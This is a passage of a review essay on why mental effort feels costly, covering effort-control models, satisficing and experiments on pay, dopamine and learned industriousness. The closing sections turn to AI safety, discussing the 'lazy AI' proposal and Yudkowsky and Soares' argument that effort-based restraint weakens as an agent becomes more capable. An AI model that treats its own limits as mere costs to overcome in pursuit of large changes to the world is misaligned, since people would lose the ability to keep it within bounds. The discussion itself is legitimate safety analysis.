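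The model also predicts that people will sometimes try too hard, because it adds up the weights of separate features and so can't represent a rule like "try harder if either feature is present, but not if both are". Lieder and colleagues describe an experiment based on this limitation. People first learned that certain ink colours, and then certain words, meant they would earn money for naming the colour. In the test, naming the colour paid off if either the colour or the word had this meaning, but if both did, people had to read the word instead. They often named the colour anyway, which was harder and less rewarding. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) later published work on this kind of error in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*. Lieder and colleagues think it could explain why someone who has learned to choose their words carefully on a certain topic might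 start composing a perfect reply to an email five minutes before giving a talk.

So people who weigh costs and benefits can still put in too much or too little effort. In this model, they learn the value of control, while the cost function stays fixed. Experience may also change the cost itself, but that is a separate claim.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

In the account so far, the person sets an intensity and gets a result. But many everyday decisions, such as choosing between two flats, have no right answer to check against, so the person has to decide for themselves when they have thought enough. *The online metacognitive control of decisions* (Bénon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the benefit of thinking is confidence, meaning the person's estimate of the chance that they are choosing the better option.

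In the model, the person has an estimate of each option's value and some uncertainty about it. With two options:

confidence ≈ s(π × gap ÷ √(3 × (σ₁ + σ₂)))

The gap is the difference between the estimated values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the variances that measure uncertainty, and s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The benefit of thinking is the confidence it produces multiplied by the importance of the decision. The cost is αz^ν, where z is the amount of thinking, α scales the cost, and ν sets how quickly it grows with z.

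Suppose the flats look worth 6 and 5, each with a variance of 1, and that after z units of thinking the variance falls to 1/(1 + z). If the gap stays the same, confidence grows like this:

| Units of thinking | Confidence | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.3% | |
| 1 | 86.0% | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 90.2% | 4.2 points |
| 3 | 92.9% | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 94.6% | 1.8 points |

If each percentage point of confidence is worth 1 and the effort of each unit of thinking subtracts 3, the person should stop after two units. More thinking would be justified if the decision were more important or less tiring.

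An earlier version of the model assumed that people decide in advance how much to think. But thinking also changes the estimates unpredictably. If the first unit of thinking reveals a damp wall and the gap grows from 1 to 2.5, confidence rises to 99% and a second unit could add almost nothing. If the first unit closes the gap, it may be worth thinking for longer than planned.

Bénon and colleagues therefore let the person reconsider throughout, comparing stopping now with the best they could expect from continuing. Finding the best policy means working backwards from the last moment at which thinking is still possible, which in the model is when the person has used up all the mental resources they can devote to the decision. The model thus combines a penalty for effort with a limit on it. The limit matters only if the penalty has not already made the person stop.

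The part of the brain that decides when to stop can rely on confidence alone, without information about how the options are being evaluated. In simulations with two very different ways of evaluating options, this policy performed nearly as well as one that used full knowledge of the process. The model also reproduces most of the well-established findings on how people choose, how long they take and how confident they feel.

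This model could explain why some people submitted their knapsack answers early, if further swaps were adding little to their confidence that they had found the best set. It also explains how they could stop early and be wrong, because people in the model stop when they are confident, even if they are mistaken. But the model was designed for choices between options, and nobody measured the knapsack solvers' confidence as they searched.

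### A cost without a source

Otto and colleagues point out that these theories assume effort is costly, so they don't explain why it is. Shenhav and colleagues based the cost on experiments in which people avoid demanding tasks, so using their theory to explain why people avoid demanding tasks would be circular.

The modellers have two replies. One is that the theory describes how people allocate control, and works with any cost that grows with the intensity of control. That cost could come from waste, information or lost opportunities. The other is to explain where the cost comes from. *A Formal Approach to Modeling the Cost of Cognitive Control* (2017) separates a cost of intensity from a cost of interaction between tasks done at the same time. Lieder and colleagues include a cost for time, set at $8 an hour, and a cost that rises with intensity. They attribute the second to overlapping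 pathways in the brain, since concentrating on colours leaves less room for anything else. This brings the theory close to the opportunity-cost model, and it shares that model's difficulties.

The form of the cost affects the theory's predictions even if its source doesn't. In the equation, the cost depends on the signal and not on the reward. But in Westbrook and colleagues' second experiment, the amount people would give up to avoid a 3-back grew almost in proportion to the offer. The theory allows for some increase, because people who stand to gain more should try harder, which raises the cost. In the accuracy example, though, increasing the reward from 10 to 50 raises the total loss from effort and mistakes by only about 60%. A modeller could choose a different cost function to match the data, but would then have to show that it also fits other experiments.

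### Telling cost, motivation and ability apart

A more practical problem is that people can try less hard, or do worse, for quite different reasons. Let c be the cost of a unit of effort, s the person's sensitivity to reward, and a, as before, how much each unit of effort helps. In the accuracy example, a person who chooses the best level of effort ends up with:

accuracy = 1 − c ÷ (a × s × R)

as long as some effort is worthwhile. Doubling the cost has exactly the same effect on accuracy as halving either of the other two.

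| Person | Effort for a reward of 10 | Accuracy for 10 | Accuracy for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.6 | 90% | 99% |
| Finds effort twice as costly | 0.9 | 80% | 98% |
| Cares half as much about the reward | 0.9 | 80% | 98% |
| Gains half as much from each unit of effort | 1.8 | 80% | 98% |

Offering more money doesn't help tell the last three people apart, because they all respond to it in the same way. A good measure of how hard each person is trying, perhaps taken from the heart, would pick out the one who gains less from effort, because that person is trying twice as hard as the other two. It would not separate the person who finds effort unpleasant from the one who cares less about rewards.

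Predicting behavior in similar tasks may not require separating the factors behind effort, since only their combination counts, but the distinction matters a great deal to a doctor. People with depression tend to do worse on tests of memory and attention. In *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026) built models with separate terms for the value of being right, the value of being wrong, the cost of effort and the belief that effort makes a difference. They simulated the effects of caring less about success, fearing failure more, and believing that one has little control. A patient who believes that trying is pointless may need different help from one who no longer enjoys succeeding, even if their scores are the same.

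*Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance* uses a model based on the theory to show how researchers can estimate a person's cost of control from their performance, and when that estimate will be mixed up with other motivational variables.

One remedy is to measure the other quantities separately, for example by testing how well someone does a task when there is no conflict, or how they choose between sums of money that require no effort. Another is to change one factor at a time for the same person, as the experiments on reward and efficacy did. If someone speeds up when their performance starts to count, their ability has not changed in the second between two trials, and there is no reason to think their cost of effort has either. This shows that the usefulness of effort affects how hard people try, but it doesn't show how costly the effort is to them.

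Lieder and colleagues instead reply that their main predictions don't depend on the exact numbers. Any version of their model in which people learn the value of control from features predicts that they will try harder when they see a colour that has come with rewards. This protects the general theory, but the fitted numbers are still hard to interpret. To match the experiments on conflict, they had to assume that being right was worth 1.6 cents to people in one study and 18 cents in another. People in the second study may have cared eleven times as much about being right, or the gap may reflect differences in how unpleasant people found the effort or how able they were.

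## Fixed limit or learned signal

A model that fits a person's choices can't show whether they stopped at a limit or because more effort no longer seemed worthwhile. Researchers can get further by changing one thing at a time, such as what people earn, how rested they are, what they believe about willpower, what they have practised, or which drug they have taken. In their simplest forms, the accounts differ about what should happen:

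| Account | More pay | Rest | "Willpower is unlimited" | Training | Stimulant drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel that runs out | No help once the fuel is gone | Gradual recovery | No lasting help | Practised task uses less fuel | More work now, less later |
| Occupied capacity | Paid task gets priority, but nothing extra fits | Recovery as soon as the task ends | No change | Practised task takes up less room | Helps only if it enlarges capacity |
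| Evolved ceiling | More effort, up to the ceiling | Same ceiling as before | No change | Same ceiling, but practised task needs less | Helps only if it lifts the ceiling |
| Learned price | More effort | Helps if it changes what else seems worth doing | More effort | More effort on new tasks too, if hard work has paid off | Helps if it changes how people weigh reward against effort |

The theories' predictions overlap more than the table shows. A fuel theory with a protected reserve, like the later version of ego depletion, also predicts that pay will help. A ceiling has no effect until someone reaches it. Every theory predicts that practising a task makes it easier, so it is more informative to test whether practice also makes people more willing to do a different hard task.

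Rest is mainly useful for testing the occupied-capacity account. If capacity is free again the moment a task ends, it can't explain why people feel more tired after six hours of letter tasks than after one, though it does fit the near-zero after-effects of a few minutes of self-control. Rest does little to separate the other accounts, because a person may recover when a fuel returns, when waste clears, or when they can do something they had put off, such as answering messages.

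### More pay

In 2003 Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva reported three experiments on whether using self-control on one task makes people do worse on the next. People who had already used self-control did worse on the later task if they had little reason to care about it. When they had a better reason, such as more money or the belief that their work would help others, they did about as well as people who had not used self-control. Many psychologists took this as evidence against the idea that the first task had used up a fixed supply of self-control.

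The result requires a depletion effect for money to remove, and the large multi-laboratory tests put that effect between zero and about 0.1. If it is 0.1 without pay and zero with pay, an experiment would need about 12,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as for the depletion effect alone. The original experiments were far smaller, so although they may have found something real, they are weak evidence for deciding between a limit and a signal.

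The direct effect of pay has much stronger support. Kukkonen et al. (2025) call the effect of incentives on effort one of the most robust findings in the study of human behavior. People in most experiments are therefore working below whatever limit they have.

This doesn't rule out a limit, which could be hard to detect. In the accuracy example from the previous section, a reward of 100 points justified 3.9 units of effort and gave 99% accuracy. Someone who could not go above 3 units would reach 97.5%. At a reward of 1,000 points, that person would still reach 97.5%, while someone without the limit would reach 99.9%. Because accuracy levels off even without a limit, a researcher would need very large rewards and a great many trials to tell whether people have reached a limit or have stopped because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

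### Beliefs about willpower

If the sense of running out is partly an expectation, changing the expectation should change how people perform. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton asked students whether strenuous mental activity drains people or energises them. Only the students who thought it drains people made more mistakes on a Stroop task after a demanding task. In another experiment, the researchers used slanted questionnaire items to nudge people toward one belief or the other and found a similar pattern. They also followed students into an exam period, when those who saw willpower as limited reported procrastinating more and eating worse.

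Vohs, Baumeister and Brandon Schmeichel (2012) partly confirmed this. Believing in unlimited willpower helped people after they had exerted a little self-control, but not after a long series of tasks. We would expect this if beliefs affect how freely people use a reserve without adding to it.

However, Nicholas Carruth, Jairo Ramos and Akira Miyake (2023) repeated the first of the 2010 experiments in a preregistered study with a larger sample, and found that students' beliefs did not change the depletion effect. Like the finding about pay, the laboratory finding is weak because a belief can't moderate an effect that is barely there. The exam-period finding doesn't have this problem, but it is a correlation, and students who struggle with self-control could easily conclude from experience that willpower is limited.

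### Rewarding effort itself

If the feeling of effort is a learned signal, it should change with experience. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger proposed in 1992 that effort can become a secondary reinforcer, something that is rewarding because it has regularly come before a reward, like the sound of a bell before food. He called the result learned industriousness. According to *Training Willpower*, a 2022 review, people who learn that hard tasks bring larger rewards start to expect a large reward whenever they feel effort.

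*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) describes an early experiment in which rats that had to press a lever hard for food later persisted longer on a runway than rats that had pressed it lightly. Students and preadolescent children rewarded for demanding tasks also persisted longer on unrelated tasks later than those rewarded for easy ones.

These studies rewarded people for completing hard tasks, so the reward was for success as well as effort. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) paid people for effort alone. In the lab, 121 people did 15 blocks of the N-back, with N from 1 to 3, and received between 1 and 60 cents after each block. Without telling them, the researchers paid 63 of them according to how much their pre-ejection period, the heart measure of exerted effort, had shortened. The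 other 58 received random amounts. Everyone then chose how difficult their arithmetic problems would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, knowing they would get no money or feedback.

People who had been paid for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the other group (p = .029). Without an adjustment for how good people thought they were at maths, the p value was .055. The researchers then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people. They couldn't measure heartbeats in these, so they based pay on the difficulty of the block. Only two of the five experiments were significant on their own. Pooled, all five gave an effect size of 0.22, which means a random person paid for difficulty would choose harder problems than a random person from the comparison group about 56% of the time.

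The effect is small, but it came from only about 15 minutes of training. It is also more credible than most in this area, because Clay and colleagues preregistered four of the five online experiments and reported every study they ran with the online design.

It is less clear what people learned. Clay and colleagues accept that people may have linked money with difficult tasks and not with trying hard, and then kept choosing difficult tasks from something like habit. The effect also lasted longer than simple conditioning would suggest. Suppose the value people attach to the feeling of effort moves a tenth of the way toward each new result, and each hard block pays 20 cents more than the average block. After five hard blocks, effort is worth about 8 cents. Once the money stops, ten unrewarded problems should bring that down to about 3 cents. But the difference between the groups held steady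 through about 50 problems in the laboratory, and online it grew slightly. Irregular rewards are known to make learned behavior last longer, and without feedback people may not have learned that effort no longer earned money. We can't tell from the data which of these explains the result.

Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, asked whether people who are paid for effort come to enjoy it. They tested 194 people with a similar procedure, and gave the comparison group the same payments in random order. During an unpaid arithmetic task, they recorded electrical activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling and the brow muscle used for frowning. After hard problems, the group paid for effort showed more activity in the smiling muscle than the comparison group. It showed no more activity in that muscle before or during the problems, and the groups did not differ in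 brow muscle activity.

The two groups also gave similar ratings of how much they wanted to do the problems and how much they liked them. The researchers had predicted a difference in both ratings, so the only evidence of enjoyment is the activity of one muscle at one stage of the task. Smiling afterwards could also be a sign of relief. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the group paid for effort, more muscle activity after hard problems went with higher ratings of liking, but they found that link in an exploratory analysis. They also excluded 11 people from the group paid for effort and only 3 from the other, mostly because of problems with equipment or instructions, which makes the groups a little harder to compare.

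A different kind of study suggests that people already have such associations before an experiment begins. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, feedback on completed subtasks made effort feel more rewarding but did not raise the amount of effort people reported. The researchers think the feedback revived links between effort and reward that people had formed long before, rather than teaching them new ones.

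### People who seek effort

Learned industriousness is one part of what Inzlicht and colleagues call the effort paradox. People usually avoid effort, but they sometimes value something more because it took effort, or choose an activity for the effort it involves. The three researchers include Amitai Shenhav, who helped devise the expected value of control, and they say their own earlier models left this out.

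They cite evidence that people will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture built by an expert. People also give more to a cancer charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic, and many animals will work for food when they could get the same food without working.

Some of this evidence is compatible with the view that effort is aversive. On one explanation, food tastes better to a tired rat because it is a relief by contrast with the unpleasant effort. Similarly, someone who values a bookcase because they struggled with it may have disliked the struggle and be justifying it afterwards. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that there is more evidence that effort adds value to its products than that people value effort for its own sake.

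They add two terms to the expected value of control to separate these possibilities. Combined, they give:

expected value = Σ Pr(outcome) × Value(outcome) × (1 + w × effort) + Reward(effort) − Cost(effort)

The weight w sets how much each unit of effort magnifies the outcome. If w is 0.1 and someone puts in 3 units of effort, winning 10 points feels like winning 13, and losing 10 feels like losing 13. If instead each unit of effort is rewarding in itself, at half a point per unit, effort adds 1.5 points whether the person wins or loses. When there is nothing to win, the magnifying term is zero, and only Reward(effort) can make a hard task attractive. The unpaid arithmetic in Clay and colleagues' experiments comes close to this case, although solving a problem may be a small prize of its own.

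The clearest evidence against treating effort as purely aversive comes from people who choose the harder option when it brings them nothing extra. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, people sorted numbers, and a quarter of them kept choosing to exert effort even when it earned no more money. Some said afterwards that they found the sorting interesting, didn't want to wait with nothing to do, or wanted to stay in practice. The task may also have been too easy to feel like work.

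Boredom probably explains a good deal of this. In 2022 Wu and colleagues reported a dozen experiments in which people chose between a demanding task, such as the Stroop, and doing nothing. They found little sign that people avoided the effort. A model in which effort only counts against an option can include avoiding boredom as a benefit. But boredom doesn't easily explain why some people reliably prefer hard thinking to a moderately engaging alternative. According to *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, such preferences differ from person to person across two tasks, even when researchers control for ability.

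Inzlicht and colleagues think that greater effort generally brings greater reward in the real world. If effort can acquire value through learning, most people should therefore have learned to like it. Clay and colleagues explain why people might learn the opposite. Trying harder improves a person's results on any one task, but people fail most often at the tasks that require the most effort. Schools and employers mainly reward success, so people may come to associate the feeling of effort with likely failure. In Clay and colleagues' data, people exerted more effort on harder N-back levels but did worse on them.

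Both descriptions are plausible, which weakens the theory. A researcher can attribute one person's dislike of effort to past failure and another's enthusiasm for puzzles to past success without knowing either person's history. Testing the theory would require measuring those histories first.

### Practice

Practice has some of the largest and most reliable effects in this field. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search for letters from one set among letters from another, always with the same set as targets. Over 2,100 trials people became much faster, and having more letters to search through slowed them less and less. The researchers then swapped the two sets, so people had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. They needed nearly 1,000 trials to perform as well as they had at the start of the experiment.

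Participants had learned to give a certain response to certain letters, and this worked against them after the swap. If practice had increased their general capacity or their tolerance for effort, the swap would not have hurt their performance so badly. So practice can reduce the need for cognitive control without changing its limit or how much effort it takes.

Training that carries over to other tasks would be evidence of a change in how unpleasant effort feels or in the limit on effort. Inzlicht and colleagues say that programmes based on practising cognitive skills have largely failed to generalise. This counts against the older idea that self-control is like a muscle that exercise strengthens for every purpose. They suggest pairing effort with reward instead.

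Physical effort offers a further test, although it may not work in the same way as mental effort. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) assigned 34 young adults to high-intensity jumping three times a week and 28 to their usual routine. After eight weeks the jumpers were no more willing to push themselves on an exercise bike, and they liked the exertion no more than before. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but the study was too small to rule out a small one. Nobody systematically rewarded the jumpers for trying hard, so the result is more relevant to practice than to learned industriousness. They also describe an earlier study in which three months of gentle exercise made inactive people give less weight to effort in their choices. Unlike the jumping study, it tested people on the kind of effort they had trained.

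### Dopamine and methylphenidate

Dopamine is a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, especially when an animal is learning about rewards or deciding whether to pursue them. Methylphenidate raises dopamine levels by slowing the removal of dopamine from the gaps between neurons. In 2020 Andrew Westbrook, who had developed the effort-discounting method, and a group in the Netherlands published an experiment in *Science*. They scanned 50 healthy adults to estimate how much dopamine each could make in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. On different days, the participants took methylphenidate, a placebo, or sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. They then chose between an easy N-back for less money and a harder one for more.

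People who could make more dopamine were more willing to take on the harder levels. Each drug raised willingness mainly in people who could make less. The researchers modeled people's choices using where they looked on the screen, and concluded that methylphenidate increased the weight people gave to the money relative to the effort. A later paper by Westbrook and others, cited by Otto and colleagues, reports that dopamine can make people less sensitive to effort, so exactly how the drug raises willingness is unsettled.

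The fuel and capacity accounts do not easily explain this result. The drug changed what people agreed to do, and they agreed before doing it. They could in principle have foreseen that the drug would make the 3-back easier, but that is a strained explanation for a change in how much weight they gave the money. The smart-drug experiment with knapsack problems gives similar evidence. Effort went up and its quality went down, as we would expect if the drugs increased willingness without loosening whatever limits good thinking.

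The dopamine findings are better evidence that people weigh effort against reward than that they learn how much weight to give effort. A single dose of a dopamine drug can't change the rewards a person has had in the past. It seems to change how the brain uses the expectations it already has. Differences between people in how much dopamine they make may also be partly inherited.

### What the signal tracks

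Hack and colleagues describe a view on which the feeling of effort signals the cost of using a limited processing capacity. On this view, mental effort involves both a limit and a signal, so there is no need to choose between them. A congestion charge is similar in that it discourages drivers from filling streets that hold only so many cars. The city can change the charge without widening the streets, and it can set the charge too high or too low.

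If so, people with more capacity should find the same task less effortful. *Short-Term Memory Capacity Predicts Willingness to Expend Cognitive Effort for Reward* reports roughly this, though people with better memories are also more likely to succeed, which alone would raise their expected reward from the harder option. The high wages people asked for to resist lures also fit, since interference prevents people from using a shared capacity for two things at once. If effort were a signal with no constraint behind it, these patterns would have to come from each person's history of success and failure. That is possible, but accuracy alone did not explain Westbrook and colleagues' discounting results.

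Evolution, experience or both could set the effort signal. Clay and colleagues suggest that people may have no inborn tendency to take the path of least effort, and that avoidance might come from individual learning and social context. Their experiments shifted choices by about a quarter of a level on a five-level scale, which shows that experience can change people's aversion to effort but not that it created the aversion. Rats also learn to avoid the more laborious arm of a maze, so human schools and workplaces can't be the only cause. Otto and colleagues add that starving flies, which stop forming memories that take a lot of energy, also represent food cues more precisely. This looks like an inherited rule for spending energy where it matters. But rats and flies learn too, and nobody has raised an animal in a world where effort never predicts failure. Most likely, evolution supplies the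 feeling of effort and an initial aversion to it, and learning strengthens or weakens that aversion in particular situations, as in the learned value of control model.

These accounts are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. If a mental capacity can serve only one demanding task at a time, the brain has a reason to limit its use by making effort feel unpleasant. Evolution could have built in that unpleasantness and also limited the energy behind the capacity. A build-up of waste over a long day could make effort more unpleasant, if the disputed glutamate result holds up. The simple fuel account is the exception, because nobody has found the fuel and the after-effects it was meant to explain have nearly vanished. A reserve that people protect could still be one of the things that determine how unpleasant effort feels.

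The evidence that people's aversion to effort changes with circumstances is strong in studies that change the reward, reasonable in those that change dopamine, and weak in those that change beliefs. The evidence that it changes with learning is small but fairly consistent, and much of it comes from one group of collaborators, so other groups need to replicate it. The evidence for a hard limit on what people can hold in mind and do at once is also strong, but most people choosing between a 1-back and a 3-back task are well short of that limit. In the terms used for machines, people seem to have an effort penalty as well as an effort cap, and the penalty usually makes them stop before they reach the cap.

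## Whether the cost of effort explains human moderation

Most people settle for a decent flat and a tolerable job and never try to run the world. If an effort penalty usually stops them in a hard task, it may also explain this wider moderation. But people also hold back because they already have what they want, are afraid, or would be stopped by others.

### Satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argued that there was no evidence that people in complex situations make the calculations economists then usually described, in which a person knows every option, works out where each one leads, and picks the best. In his example, someone selling a house has to accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives. The seller decides on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Chess players do much the same when they play a move that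 forces mate without checking whether another move would too.

Simon called the acceptable level an aspiration level. It rises when people find good options easily and falls when they struggle to find any.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) contrasted satisficing with a theory by the economist George Stigler, in which someone buying a used car keeps looking until the cost of one more search equals the expected gain. Simon thought this was too much to expect of the buyer, who would have to estimate those costs and gains in a situation that was already too complicated. But he allowed that an aspiration level that adjusts to experience might lead to the same choices in the long run.

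So a satisficer needs only an aspiration level and some way of adjusting it, and doesn't have to find thinking unpleasant. The claim that people are moderate because effort is costly is closer to Stigler's theory than to Simon's.

### Where a maximiser stops

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment uses a ticket game to show how a search cost can make a maximiser behave like a satisficer. For a fee c, a machine prints a ticket with a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets, then cash in the best one for its face value.

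Suppose the best ticket so far is worth m. The next one will beat it with probability 1 − m, and if it does, it will beat it by (1 − m)/2 on average. So:

expected gain from one more ticket = (1 − m)²/2

The player should stop when the expected gain from another ticket is no larger than c, which happens when the best value so far, m, reaches 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five is at least that good, so the player buys five on average.

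A player who takes the first ticket above 0.8 is maximising their average winnings after fees, even though an observer would see them ignore better tickets the machine might have printed.

Now multiply the prizes by 100 and leave the fee at 0.02. The fee is now a hundred times smaller relative to the prize, and the threshold rises:

| Prizes multiplied by | Stop at a ticket of | Average number of tickets |
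|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 |

If effort is all that restrains people, they should become less moderate as the stakes rise. (A limit on the number of tickets would change this, as would a friend who bought them for free.)

People try harder for more money in the laboratory, which fits the table. But the effort cost that Westbrook and colleagues measured grew almost in proportion to the offer. If the fee in the ticket game also grew in proportion to the prize, the threshold would stay at 0.8 whatever the stakes. Westbrook and colleagues tested only offers from $1 to $5, so we can't tell whether the pattern holds when someone's career or fortune is at stake.

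### Searching for the largest sum

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people stop searching at a threshold. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so the students had to work out its value. Most amounts were small, with an average of about $4, and none was above $35. At the end, the students received what they had chosen in two rounds picked at random.

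In the first experiment, 22 students had as long as they liked. They still missed the best option 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the best amount. With 40 long sums to search, they missed it 65% of the time.

In the second experiment, with 76 students, the computer recorded each student's current selection at a random moment within two minutes, and only that selection counted. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected, which let the researchers follow their search. The students usually moved from smaller to larger amounts and stopped once they found one above a certain level. A threshold rule matched about 86% of their decisions to continue or stop when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for random decisions. Students whose first amount was large stopped quickly, so they were not simply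 searching for a fixed time.

The students surely preferred $20 to $12, and would have taken the $20 if someone had pointed it out. They stopped because finding the $20 took time and effort, not because they were content. This is a fairly clear case of moderation caused by the burden of searching.

The thresholds themselves are harder to explain. Caplin and colleagues proved that someone who weighs the effort of searching against the expected gain should have a lower threshold when each sum takes more effort, but the same threshold however many options there are. These are their estimates for the first experiment:

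| Number of options | Threshold, short sums | Threshold, long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $11.73 | $8.39 |
| 40 | $16.38 | $10.39 |

The students did settle for less when the sums were long, but they also held out for more when the list was longer, which the theory doesn't predict. Applied to the students' thresholds, the theory's formula implies that the effort of checking one short sum was worth about 32 cents to a student with 10 options and only 6 or 7 cents to a student with 40. It is hard to see why the same arithmetic would be so much less unpleasant in a longer list. More likely, the students expected a longer list to contain something better and raised their aspirations, as Simon had suggested people do.

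The theory also predicts that thresholds fall during a round in the second experiment, because later changes of selection were less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence of this. They suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many situations instead of calculating the best rule for each one. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between products and also found a stopping rule that mixes optimal search with satisficing.

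### Shortcuts as good use of limited thinking

The idea that people weigh effort against reward may survive these results if it doesn't require them to do the weighing each time. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that people's mental shortcuts are close to the best use of limited time and mental resources. For a given situation, the best shortcut is the one with the highest value of:

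expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

They call a mind that uses such shortcuts resource-rational. A person doesn't have to solve this equation, because evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly solved it. This answers Simon's objection that Stigler's buyer has too much to calculate. Someone who wants to win at least $5 can pick the second of seven gambles, which always pays more than that, without looking at the other five. On this view, that is a sensible habit because looking at the other gambles is rarely worth the time.

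But people don't always economise on thought. Lieder and Griffiths cite work by Holmes and Cohen (2014) on tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, in which people gathered more evidence than would have maximised their earnings per second. The knapsack solvers also spent most of their search time after the average gain had fallen to zero. A simple aversion to effort would lead people to think too little in these cases.

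Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach mainly as a method for building models. When a model's predictions fail, the researcher can revise the assumed limits and costs and try again. This is a reasonable way to learn about the mind, but a researcher can probably find some effort cost that fits almost any moderate behavior. The explanation is convincing only if someone has measured the cost separately.

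### Wanting only so much

If the tickets in the ticket game were free, a player who had stopped at 0.8 only because of the fee would keep going until they got as close to 1 as possible. But a player who needs 0.8 to pay the rent and has no use for more would stop at 0.8 with or without the fee.

Few people are quite like that second player, but with most things, having more eventually adds little value. Simon noted that a seller does better to get $25,000 for a house than $16,000, but if both prices are very satisfactory, sorting prices into just acceptable and unacceptable loses little.

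Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, come close to testing what people want when getting it takes no effort. They asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022), Bain says people might have given lower answers if they had imagined long working hours, risky investments or crime. The researchers therefore asked them to choose a prize in an imaginary lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion, with each prize ten times the previous one. They told people the chances of winning were the same for every prize, according to ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life*.

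If effort were the only thing that moderated people, they should all have chosen $100 billion. Between 8% and 39% did, depending on the country. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. The United States was an exception, where most people wanted at least €95 million, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*.

This is good evidence that many people want only a limited amount for themselves, though the limit can be high. However, the prizes were hypothetical, and people may not know how they would feel about a second $10 million once they had the first. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. People who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, with no sign that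 the effect was fading. So extra money can continue to benefit people, even those who would have said they could do without it.

Wants can also grow. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, by Bain and Bongiorno, reanalysed 16 years of US survey data from 11,865 people. The economist Richard Easterlin had used parts of the same data to argue that people always want about two more things than they have, from a list of ten such as a second car or a holiday home. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* reports that in the full data, people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and many people had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, but that share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Journal reviewers rightly objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, but this applies equally to Easterlin's analysis, and the question about wanting a lot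 of money doesn't depend on the list.

### Ambitious and tireless people

The people who chose the top prize tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. Most of them presumably lead ordinary lives, and limited wants can't explain why. The effort of pursuing more is a reasonable alternative explanation.

If effort were the main thing that keeps people moderate, those who seek out demanding thought should have unusually extreme aims. Experiments on effort have measured which tasks these people choose, not how ambitious they are, so we don't know whether this is true. Everyday experience suggests the link is weak. A surgeon can work eighty hours a week for decades and still obey the law, keep to the hospital's budget and accept losing a vote.

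Often the immoderate option takes less effort. Stealing from the till is easier than earning the money, and lying on a job application is easier than getting the qualification. An aversion to effort would push people toward both. If they refuse, it is probably because they think it wrong, care about the people they would hurt, or expect to be caught. Bain notes that Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist, gave similar reasons why most people's desires are not excessive, including prudence, justice and sympathy.

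Fear of risk can even make people think harder. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and they could not work out the odds. They avoided that option and tried to invent safer ones that the problem didn't offer. Inventing options takes more thought than picking one, so they were moderate in spite of the effort.

Some of what people call laziness is also conformity. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post that proposes making AI systems lazy, says that ordinary people like comfort, fear hard work and are content to do what everyone else is doing, so they don't seek power. But conformity makes people moderate only if those around them are moderate.

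Limited money is a separate reason for moderation. A player who can afford only three tickets will stop after three, whatever they want and however little they mind the effort, but would lose this restraint if they became rich.

### The friendly genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar point to argue that human laziness is a poor model for a safe AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe conversations with people who say they have no vast ambitions. They ask these people to imagine a friendly genie who grants what they really want and truthfully lists any side effects they would care about. They then ask whether such a person could be talked into considering a wish to wipe out malaria.

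Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many people would agree. If so, those people wanted a large change to the world all along, and seemed unambitious only because it would have taken too much effort. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can be lazy without being easily satisfied. They add that someone smarter or richer can change more with the same effort, so the same degree of laziness would restrain that person less. In the ticket game, this is like lowering the fee.

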